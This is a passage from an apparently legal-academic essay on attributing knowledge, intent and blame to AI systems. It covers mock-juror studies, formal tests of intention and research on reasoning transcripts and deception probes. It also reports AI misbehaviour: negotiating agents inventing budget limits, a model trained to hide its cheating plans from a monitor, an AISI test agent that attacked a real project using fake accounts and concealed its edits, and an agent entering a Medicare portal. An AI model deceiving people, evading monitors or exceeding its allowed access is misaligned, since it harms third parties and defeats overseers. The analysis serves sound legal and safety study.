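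In scenarios where the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if the pollution made people ill than if nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people look harder for a responsible human when there are victims, but they did not test this.

The researchers tested whether people meant "knew" literally. On a single screen, participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, and was aware of it. Someone who thought of robot knowledge as a figure of speech could have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot. Participants showed no significant preference of this kind.

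This is weaker evidence than it may seem that participants believed the robot literally knew something. The story told them "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing required little more than remembering it. It also called the robot "he" and said he could make his own decisions. Participants may not have distinguished finely between the four statements for either a human or a robot. The result shows that people will accept the sentence "the robot knew", but they might do so without thinking that a robot's knowledge is like a person's.

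### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each either a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver stays safely in lane and the backup wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. People blamed the backup heavily whether it was a machine (84 out of 100) or a human (87).

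In the other story, the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the backup fails to intervene, so both are at fault. The 786 participants then gave these ratings, which combine blame with responsibility for causing the death:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
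| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the machine less for the same mistake when it shared the driving with a human than when another machine was involved. A second study, with 779 people, found the same reduction. In a third, with 973 people, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference between humans and machines disappeared.

Awad and colleagues could not explain the effect. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so the effect does not seem to come from lower expectations of machines. People also gave some blame to someone who was only a passenger in a fully automated car.

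Awad and colleagues predicted from these results that juries would be too lenient towards carmakers when both the driver and the car had failed. The *Benavides* jury assigned more fault to the driver than to Tesla, but it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which does not seem lenient. One verdict cannot show whether the prediction is right, since the driver may have deserved the larger share of fault.

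However, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than they blamed humans. Differences in who erred, and how, probably explain some of the disagreement between studies.

### AI teammates and AI agents

Two sets of experiments from 2026 test whether the pattern extends beyond cars. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 296 to 602 participants each. The stories described two-member teams at a bank that caused harm while processing loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, and did not make clear which member was at fault. Across the studies, people gave a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another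 human (d = 0.24 to 0.71).

The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose its actions. Their results support those of Awad and colleagues, but all four studies used bank loans and none was preregistered (the researchers had not published their plans in advance).

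Carro and Lagnado had about 160 people rate blame in scenarios where an AI agent hacks into bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan came from its user. When the user had ordered the hacking, people rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. These ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal for itself.

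These findings can be reconciled with the car experiments. A user who asks an AI to make money has not obviously done anything wrong, so only the AI is at fault, like the backup driver that swerves. When the user orders a crime and the AI commits it, both have done wrong, and people again blame the human more. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instructions and the human doing the hacking. People saw the human hacker as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same hacking.

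When the AI had chosen to hack, participants also rated it as better able than its user to foresee the losses, by 69 points to 42. That would be awkward in court, where the question is what the user or the developer could have foreseen. When another version mentioned the developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause of the losses and the user as less of one, but their view of the AI did not change.

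### Mock jurors who cannot blame the AI

A real jury cannot assign a share of the fault to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested who is assigned that share instead. They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests for fault, such as whether a party took reasonable care. Each participant then divided the fault in two incidents among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI. In one incident, an AI system deletes files from a shared server whose manager has ignored two emails recommending backups.

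Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both incidents, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide it again. Three participants had started with identical answers about a leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers were very different:

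| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the deployer. The second divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, and the third put more blame on the victim and the user. If the loss were $100,000 and compensation were reduced by the victim's percentage of fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first division and $75,000 under the third.

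In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people like the second participant, who only scaled up their earlier answers. Without them it falls to 27%, which is probably the fairer measure. Some of those remaining people may also have simply changed their minds. Nguyen and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still available.

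The last part of the experiment tested legal instructions. Some participants learned of a rule under which a small change in fault can greatly change the compensation, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50% to blame. A calculator showed them the result as they answered. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned rules without a threshold. One participant lowered the victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before.

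### From short stories to real juries

These experiments assign versions of a story at random, so they can show that a change in the story caused a change in people's answers. They are much less useful for predicting how large the change would be in court. Each reader in the Mrs Smith experiment saw only one description of the fire, while jurors hear each side attack the other's description. In *Benavides*, for example, Tesla could explain that the software which had detected the pedestrian could not brake.

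Hearing both sides might cancel the effect of a loaded phrase, or lawyers might strengthen the effect by repeating the phrase throughout the trial. Wording still mattered to people who watched the Super Bowl video, so extra evidence does not automatically remove the effect. But the video was only six seconds long, so it is weak evidence of how wording would matter after days of expert testimony.

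The stories also told participants that Jarvis knew about the pollution, which a court would have to infer from emails and testimony. Even Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors, who received legal training, worked alone online for a median of 48 minutes and never discussed the case. None of the experiments tested judges, who decided disputes such as *Quoine* without a jury.

### Misleading words or useful shorthand

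Some researchers think it is dangerous to describe machines with mental-state words. Stuart and Kneer quote Shevlin and Halina's warning that such words may invite "premature conclusions of ethical or legal significance". Iyad Rahwan, who worked on both the art and the car experiments, argued in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that humanising AI causes problems in assigning responsibility.

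Alternatively, "the car saw her" may be convenient shorthand that listeners correct for because they know a car is not a person. The nearly identical averages in the Dr. A.I. experiment fit this view, as does Nguyen and colleagues' finding that people who saw everyday AI systems as more human-like were barely more likely to blame the AI (correlations of 0.11 and 0.12). One of their participants gave the AI 20% of the fault for the leaked manuscript and explained that "it is up to the deployer to teach it" what to keep confidential. The art experiments found a stronger link between seeing an AI as human-like and holding it responsible, so the question is still open.

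Listeners may well correct for the suggestion that a machine has a mind, but the words can still mislead them about what the machine did. Someone who read that Uber's car "saw" the pedestrian in Tempe could be certain that cars have no minds and still conclude, wrongly, that the software had recognised a person. Common sense about machines would not correct that mistake, because the reader would need to know what the log contained.

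An expert who explains a log to a jury chooses the words the jury hears, much as a court interpreter does. Fausey and Boroditsky describe a California case in which a Spanish-speaking defendant said "se me cayó", roughly "it happened to me that she fell", and the court heard "I dropped her". None of these experiments shows how much the choice of words matters when an expert describes a machine's log. A direct test would give mock juries the same log and cross-examination, and vary only the words the expert used for what the car had detected.

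## Technical tests of whether a system acted on purpose

Computer scientists have tried to define "on purpose" in a way investigators can check without deciding whether a machine has a mind. Most of their definitions use a counterfactual test, under which a system aimed at an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not served that outcome. Michael Coscia, for example, would have had no reason to place his decoy orders if prices had been certain to move his way without them, so he placed them to move prices.

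In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

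### A formal definition of intention

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, turned this idea into a formula. An agent that performs action a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if there is a set O′, containing O and possibly other outcomes, for which:

```
Σ Pr(M,u) · U(w[M, A←a, u])
   ≤  max over a′ in REF(a) of  Σ Pr(M,u) · U(w[M, A←a′, O′←o′(a), u])
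```

Each pair (M,u) is one way the world might work, and Pr is the probability the agent gives it. The resulting world is w, and U is how much the agent values that world. The left side is the value the agent expects from action a. The right side is the value it would expect from the best alternative in a comparison set, REF(a), if the outcomes in O′ were fixed as action a would have left them. If the alternative is at least as good with those outcomes fixed, then those outcomes were the agent's reason for choosing a. The definition also requires that no smaller set than O′ meet this condition, which excludes side effects.

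Suppose getting the insurance money is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage is worth -20. Burning the garage is then worth 80 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he would get the money either way, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and he would no longer burn it, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car would be destroyed either way, the values would stay at 80 and 0 because Bob doesn't care about the car. He would still burn the garage, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

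The larger set O′ accounts for agents with several reasons for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if one of them were certain to die anyway, so he would not count as intending either death under a test that fixed one death at a time.

The result can depend on how an expert sets up the model. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop where it hits one man and stops. If the expert models hitting the man and his death as separate events, the person who diverted the trolley counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If the expert models them as one event, the person counts as intending the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about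 the right model, and opposing experts in a trial would have a strong incentive to disagree.

Ward and colleagues corrected a later step in the definition, which identifies the result the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner chose the best result the agent thought possible, even if the agent could not influence it. The newer definition excludes results the agent had no way of influencing. Suppose an app earns a reward whenever someone watches its videos, and the surest way to earn it is for the user to fall asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the app intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. Under the newer one, it intends them to watch when it shows them addictive videos.

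Both definitions cover only what lawyers call direct intent, roughly the "purpose" grade in the *Model Penal Code*. If Bob was practically certain that the fire would destroy Alice's car, then under the code he destroyed it knowingly. A system could therefore be found to have no harmful intent under these definitions and still cause a harm that it had predicted was almost inevitable.

### Testing behaviour directly

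The formula requires the agent's beliefs and preferences, which are hard to extract from a neural network, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. The investigator changes the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the system behaves differently.

They applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers had trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the system carried on to the right-hand end, so it had not been aiming to collect the coin. A system trained with coins in many places did change its route.

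With language models, changing the situation can also give the model new information. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they named the explosive and added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew how.

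Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the new wording changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. A court would want to know whether GPT-4 recognised the purpose before the sentence was added, but the test cannot show this.

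### A score for a car and a pedestrian

A different method measures how close a system came to making an event as likely as possible. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start with a model of the road that lists every possible state, the actions available to the car, and the probability of each next state. The car's policy, π, is the rule that assigns an action to each state. For a state s and a set of collision states S_I, they define the "intention-quotient" as:

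```
          Pπ(Reach(S_I), s) − Pmin|Π(Reach(S_I), s)
ρπ(s) =  ────────────────────────────────────────────
         Pmax|Π(Reach(S_I), s) − Pmin|Π(Reach(S_I), s)
```

Pπ is the probability of a collision under the car's actual policy. Pmin and Pmax are the lowest and highest collision probabilities among the policies in a comparison set, Π. A quotient of 0 means that no policy in Π would have made a collision less likely, and 1 means that none would have made it more likely.

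Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the chance of a collision is 10% under the most careful policy, 90% under the most dangerous and 74% under the car's own. The quotient is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.8. If the road is icy and the three figures are 70%, 90% and 86%, the quotient is again 0.8, but the car could have done little to change the outcome. The method therefore also reports the denominator, called the "scope of agency", which is 0.8 on the dry road and 0.2 on the ice. To score a whole journey, it averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the car had more influence.

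The result also depends on which driving policies the car's behaviour is compared with. A car that never moves will hardly ever hit anyone, so including it would make almost any normal driving look dangerous. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated crash in which a car hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 and an agency of at least 0.5 to count the behaviour as evidence of intent. The crash alone gave a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of 0.18, which was inconclusive. They then varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency 0.50, and they concluded that there was evidence the car had meant to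 hit the pedestrian. Two other driving policies scored 0.53 and 0.14 in the same situation.

The agency figure only just reached the threshold, and the researchers chose the thresholds themselves. A bigger problem is that cars with very different aims can all score highly. On the dry road above, where the chance of a collision ranges from 10% to 90%, three invented cars might score as follows:

| Car | Chance of collision | Quotient |
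|---|---|---|
| Accelerates towards pedestrians in order to hit them | 90% | 1.0 |
| Keeps to its schedule and gives no weight to pedestrians | 82% | 0.9 |
| Would brake for pedestrians, but its sensors miss this one | 82% | 0.9 |

All three cars pass the 0.75 threshold, although only one was aiming at the pedestrian. The second car's design might support a finding that its maker was reckless, while the third car may just be faulty. Uber's car in Tempe would probably also score highly for much of the last six seconds before the crash, because it kept going while its software predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of its way.

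To tell the first car from the second, an investigator needs a scenario in which hitting the pedestrian would be inconvenient, such as one where the pedestrian steps back onto the pavement. The first car would swerve after them, while the second would drive on. Small variations on the original crash might never include such a scenario. Telling the second car from the third requires evidence of what the sensors registered. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show what an agent believed about the world, which is one reason they claim to offer only incomplete evidence of intent.

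The method also needs an accurate model of the road and everyone on it. In a trial, the parties could argue at length about the probability that a cautious pedestrian steps out in front of a car.

### Asking a program "what if"

Some of the same researchers built soid, a tool that avoids modelling the road. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes how an investigator can use soid after a crash to query a decision program about what it did, what it might have done in different circumstances, and what it would have done in all of them.

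The tool starts from the program's log. Suppose the log records another car's position as 1.376. The investigator can replace that number with a range, such as 1.0 to 1.5, and ask whether the program would still have moved forward. The tool traces the paths the program could take for inputs in that range and turns them into a logical formula. A solver then either proves that the program would have moved forward for every position in the range or finds a position for which it would not. Ordinary testing would check only a sample of positions.

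In their main example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has priority and is signalling a right turn. The self-driving car pulls out, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car might have been reasonable, impatient, or looking for a chance to cause a crash, perhaps as part of an insurance fraud. Two questions are enough to tell these explanations apart:

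| Type of car | Could a different signal have made it stay put? | Had it arrived first, with the other car not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Looking for a crash | No | Yes |

The quotient method lacks scenarios like the one in the second question. An impatient car has no reason to give up its turn, while a car looking for a crash might wait to lure the other driver out. Judson and colleagues point out that the reasonable car and the crash-seeking car could give the same verbal explanation, that a crash seemed unlikely and moving forward served the car's goal.

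The investigator needs a copy of the program, its logs, and an explanation of what the inputs and outputs mean, but doesn't need to understand the code. The copy must presumably be the version that was running at the time, since manufacturers update their software. Claimants may struggle to get this copy. In the nH Predict case, for example, the court refused to order disclosure of the source code.

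The tool can determine what the program would have decided, but not whether a different decision would have prevented the crash. Its proofs take far more computing power than ordinary testing, which limits the size of program it can analyze. Judson and colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated car, so it is not yet known whether it can handle the software in a real one.

### Measuring purpose in language-model agents

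AI agents built on language models are much harder to analyse this way, so recent work mostly observes what they do. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent in people.

In the first, they told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged its work by withholding software it needed, denying it permission to use certain files, occupying its network port with another program, and corrupting its settings partway through. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures, and recorded the agent's actions and intermediate reasoning.

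The agent never switched to a different goal, even in trials where it gave up, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. It finished more often when all four kinds of failure were active than when the sabotage was mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that severe failures forced it to abandon its approach and try another, such as a different programming language. In several trials they counted as giving up, the agent had written complete code that the sabotaged environment could not run.

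The second experiment consisted of 100 negotiations over a software licence. One agent had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and obtain the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents proposed terms that were not in their instructions and misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits and cost constraints.

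Gervais and Nay warn that their controlled tests of selected behaviours do not represent all AI systems and do not show consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They present this as another example of machine autonomy, but it also makes the results less reliable, because an AI system helped judge whether AI systems were behaving purposefully. They report few figures beyond the number of trials and the absence of changed goals.

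The persistence result is limited evidence of intent because the agent that kept trying to build a server was pursuing a goal the researchers had assigned. The negotiation result is more interesting because nobody had asked for false statements, although the agents could have learned such tactics from human writing. A counterfactual test could strengthen this result. The researchers could tell the buyer's agent that the price was fixed and see whether it still invented a budget limit. If it stopped, that would be good evidence that the false statement was a means of lowering the price.

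Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a general score in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting tasks unprompted), persistence over time, and coherence. The average would place the system at one of five levels, with closer human oversight at higher levels. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical contract-drafting system would average about 3.0, which would place it at the second-highest level.

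An average can hide the quality that matters most in a particular case. A system with scores of 4, 0, 4, 4 and 3 also averages 3.0, but the zero is for foresight, so it would be odd to treat the system as having expected the harm it caused. The score also describes a system's general capabilities, and cannot show whether it aimed at a particular result. Chiappetta and Mahari call their test a proposal, not a validated benchmark. They have not established whether different evaluators would give the same scores, or how to stop a system from behaving differently during evaluation.

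### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text looks like a record of what the model "knew", and Gervais and Nay relied on it when they counted how often their agent referred to earlier failures. Evidence from 2025 suggests that the text is much more reliable for showing that a model used a piece of information than for showing that the model did not.

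In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions the information that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that seemed to reveal the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates may differ for newer models, but a lawyer could not safely argue that a model ignored a fact just because its reasoning left it out.

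Incriminating reasoning is more useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. A second model caught 95% of instances of two common forms of cheating when it could read this reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

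The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed cheating. The model kept cheating but learned to leave its plans to cheat out of its reasoning. Anyone relying on a reasoning record that shows no plan to cheat should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalized the model for the content of its reasoning.

### Later explanations

Asking a model afterwards why it did something is even less reliable. A new session has no memory of the incident, so the model has to work out an explanation from whatever records it is given, much as an outsider would.

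Even an explanation given immediately can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

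In a later experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it.

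This suggests that the model was partly checking its earlier internal state, not just rereading the text. But its sincere-sounding account of its intention was false, because Lindsey had supplied the word. In another of his tests, the best models detected an inserted concept only about 20% of the time.

### Readings of internal states

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to recognise deception in Llama 3.3 70B. Their tests included a scenario in which the model concealed insider trading. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary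 conversations, but the researchers did not consider them robust enough to use as a defence against deception.

A 1% false alarm rate is a serious problem in a large search. If 100 of a company's 100,000 chatbot replies are deceptive, the probe might catch 97 of them but would also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged replies would be deceptive. The probe could help an investigator decide which replies to read, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that a particular reply was deceptive.

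A probe can also find information that the model never used. Tesla made a similar argument in *Benavides*, where the software that had identified the parked Tahoe could not apply the brakes. To find out whether internal information affected a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that information and see whether the behaviour changes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas. They replaced it with one of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

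This is the counterfactual test applied inside the system, and it is probably the closest current methods come to showing that a model acted on something it had registered. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers of commercial models rarely give outsiders. It also often gives no clear answer. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

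## Incident reports and lawsuits about AI agents and chatbots

In July 2026, an AI agent in a British government test attacked a real open-source software project. The investigators who later replayed the incident could read the model's full written reasoning and rerun the same moment with different facts, which outsiders can rarely do. Even so, they found no simple answer to whether the agent knew its target was real.

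### The attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models can hack by having agents retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

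In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake accounts to press the human maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. In August, AISI reported that it had found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI (2026) went further in its October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and wrote that there had been none.

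The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agent did all this "without human instruction". Nobody had told it to deceive people, or told it not to, but people had set its goal and connected it to the internet. In some runs they had also given it a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. If the attack had hurt someone, the second admission would probably matter more in a negligence claim than anything the agent believed.

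### What Mythos 5 "knew"

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and reasoned that they were part of the exercise. If that was why it attacked, telling it that they were not part of the exercise should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the internet so that nobody could be hurt. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

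With about four additions, the model more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. The attack rate fell only when the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, and it then attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The facts about the maintainer therefore had no measurable effect on the agent's behavior, but an order had a large effect. By the counterfactual test that computer scientists use for intent, the agent's belief that the maintainer was simulated was probably not its reason for attacking. A model that detected that the replay itself was simulated might have discounted the new information, but in a related set of tests, fewer than 10% of Mythos 5's runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

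It is harder to say whether the agent knew it was attacking a real person. A human who told a colleague "this would hurt a real person" and then did it could hardly deny knowing, but the model answered the questions in one run and attacked in another, and nobody questioned it during the attack. Its answers show that it could draw the right conclusion from the information it had, but they don't show that it did so while attacking.

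A model's written reasoning helps only a little in establishing whether it was aware of a risk. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. The *Model Penal Code* uses awareness of a risk to separate recklessness from negligence, so two runs of the same model could be graded differently. A model's reasoning can also leave out things that influenced it, so a run that doesn't mention harm is only weak evidence that the model was unaware of the risk.

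The researchers suspect the models of "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 cited the project's instruction file for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, in which case it would be acceptable to continue.

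Mythos 5 had the evidence and misread it. This looks like wilful blindness, but it does not fit the legal tests well because Mythos 5 did not avoid the evidence. A human defendant who reasoned this way might escape a finding of knowledge and still be reckless, although a jury might well doubt that the belief was sincere.

### "A severe form of dishonesty"

Anthropic called the agent's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Dishonesty, in a functional sense, is easier to establish here than the agent's knowledge that the maintainer was real. The agent had created the accounts, so it had the information that they did not belong to independent people. The accounts' purpose was to make the maintainer think that other people supported the code.

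English law requires more. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in *Ivey v Genting Casinos*, a court first decides what the defendant actually believed about the facts, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest given that belief. Lying to get malicious code approved is dishonest if the defendant believes the listener is a stranger, but not if the defendant believes the listener is an actor in a training exercise. If a court applied this test to the agent as if it were a person, the answer would depend on the same unresolved question of what the agent believed about the maintainer.

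Anthropic did not need to resolve that to describe behaviour it wants its models to avoid. But a lawyer could quote the phrase as if the company had admitted that its model knew the truth and lied.

The investigation is better evidence of what people can now foresee. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none. After these results, a company that gives Mythos 5 a hard hacking task and open internet access could not easily call such an attack unforeseeable. The low figures may understate the risk, because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected an alignment test and may have behaved better as a result.

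### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A month before the British test, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website during a more ordinary task. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises the company's account. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. After having trouble finding the figures, the model gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

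Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information.

People disagreed about how to describe what the agent had done. SBS used "hacked", while OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Albanese said that the model "didn't accept no for an answer". But The Record examined archived versions of the portal and found that it had allowed guest access since March 2025, so the agent may partly have been using the site as it was designed to be used. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was unclear whether the incident was a hack. The Record published its analysis before OpenAI's fuller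 account, so it does not cover the commands the company later described.

The choice of verb could matter in a prosecution. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the basic offence of unauthorised access covers only data behind some form of access control, and the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Open guest access would help a defendant argue that the data had no such control. Prosecutors would also need to show that a person or company had the required intent and knowledge, and OpenAI's account suggests that nobody there knew what the agent was doing at the time. "Didn't accept no for an answer" is a fair description of an agent that tries one route after another, but it does not show that any person intended unauthorised access.

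### What OpenAI knew and when

Documents that the government released in November give a detailed chronology, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
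| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told, nine days after the email |

OpenAI seems to have had records of the breach for up to eight weeks before its staff noticed it. They found it while reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". For the period before that, a claimant could argue at most that OpenAI had constructive knowledge, because a reasonable developer would have been monitoring an experimental agent with internet access. OpenAI had actual knowledge by 12 August at the latest, and it waited another 29 days to tell the agency.

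OpenAI's knowledge of the breach, or at least its first notice, was incomplete. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its public post later that month, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. So OpenAI knew about the breach in August, but this doesn't establish that it understood how far the breach went.

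The Australian government also had information that nobody had read, since the email sat in the inbox for almost 36 hours.

Albanese blamed OpenAI more for the delay than for the access itself, saying the company had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that the company apologised and promised an Australian task force.

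The government set up its own taskforce, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law. It had imposed no sanction when the breach became public in late September. Information Age reported in December that the incident had strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Neither the government nor OpenAI treated the agent as responsible. OpenAI apologised for what its models had done and for its own slow response, which it could do without admitting that anyone had known about the access at the time.

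### Automatic flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

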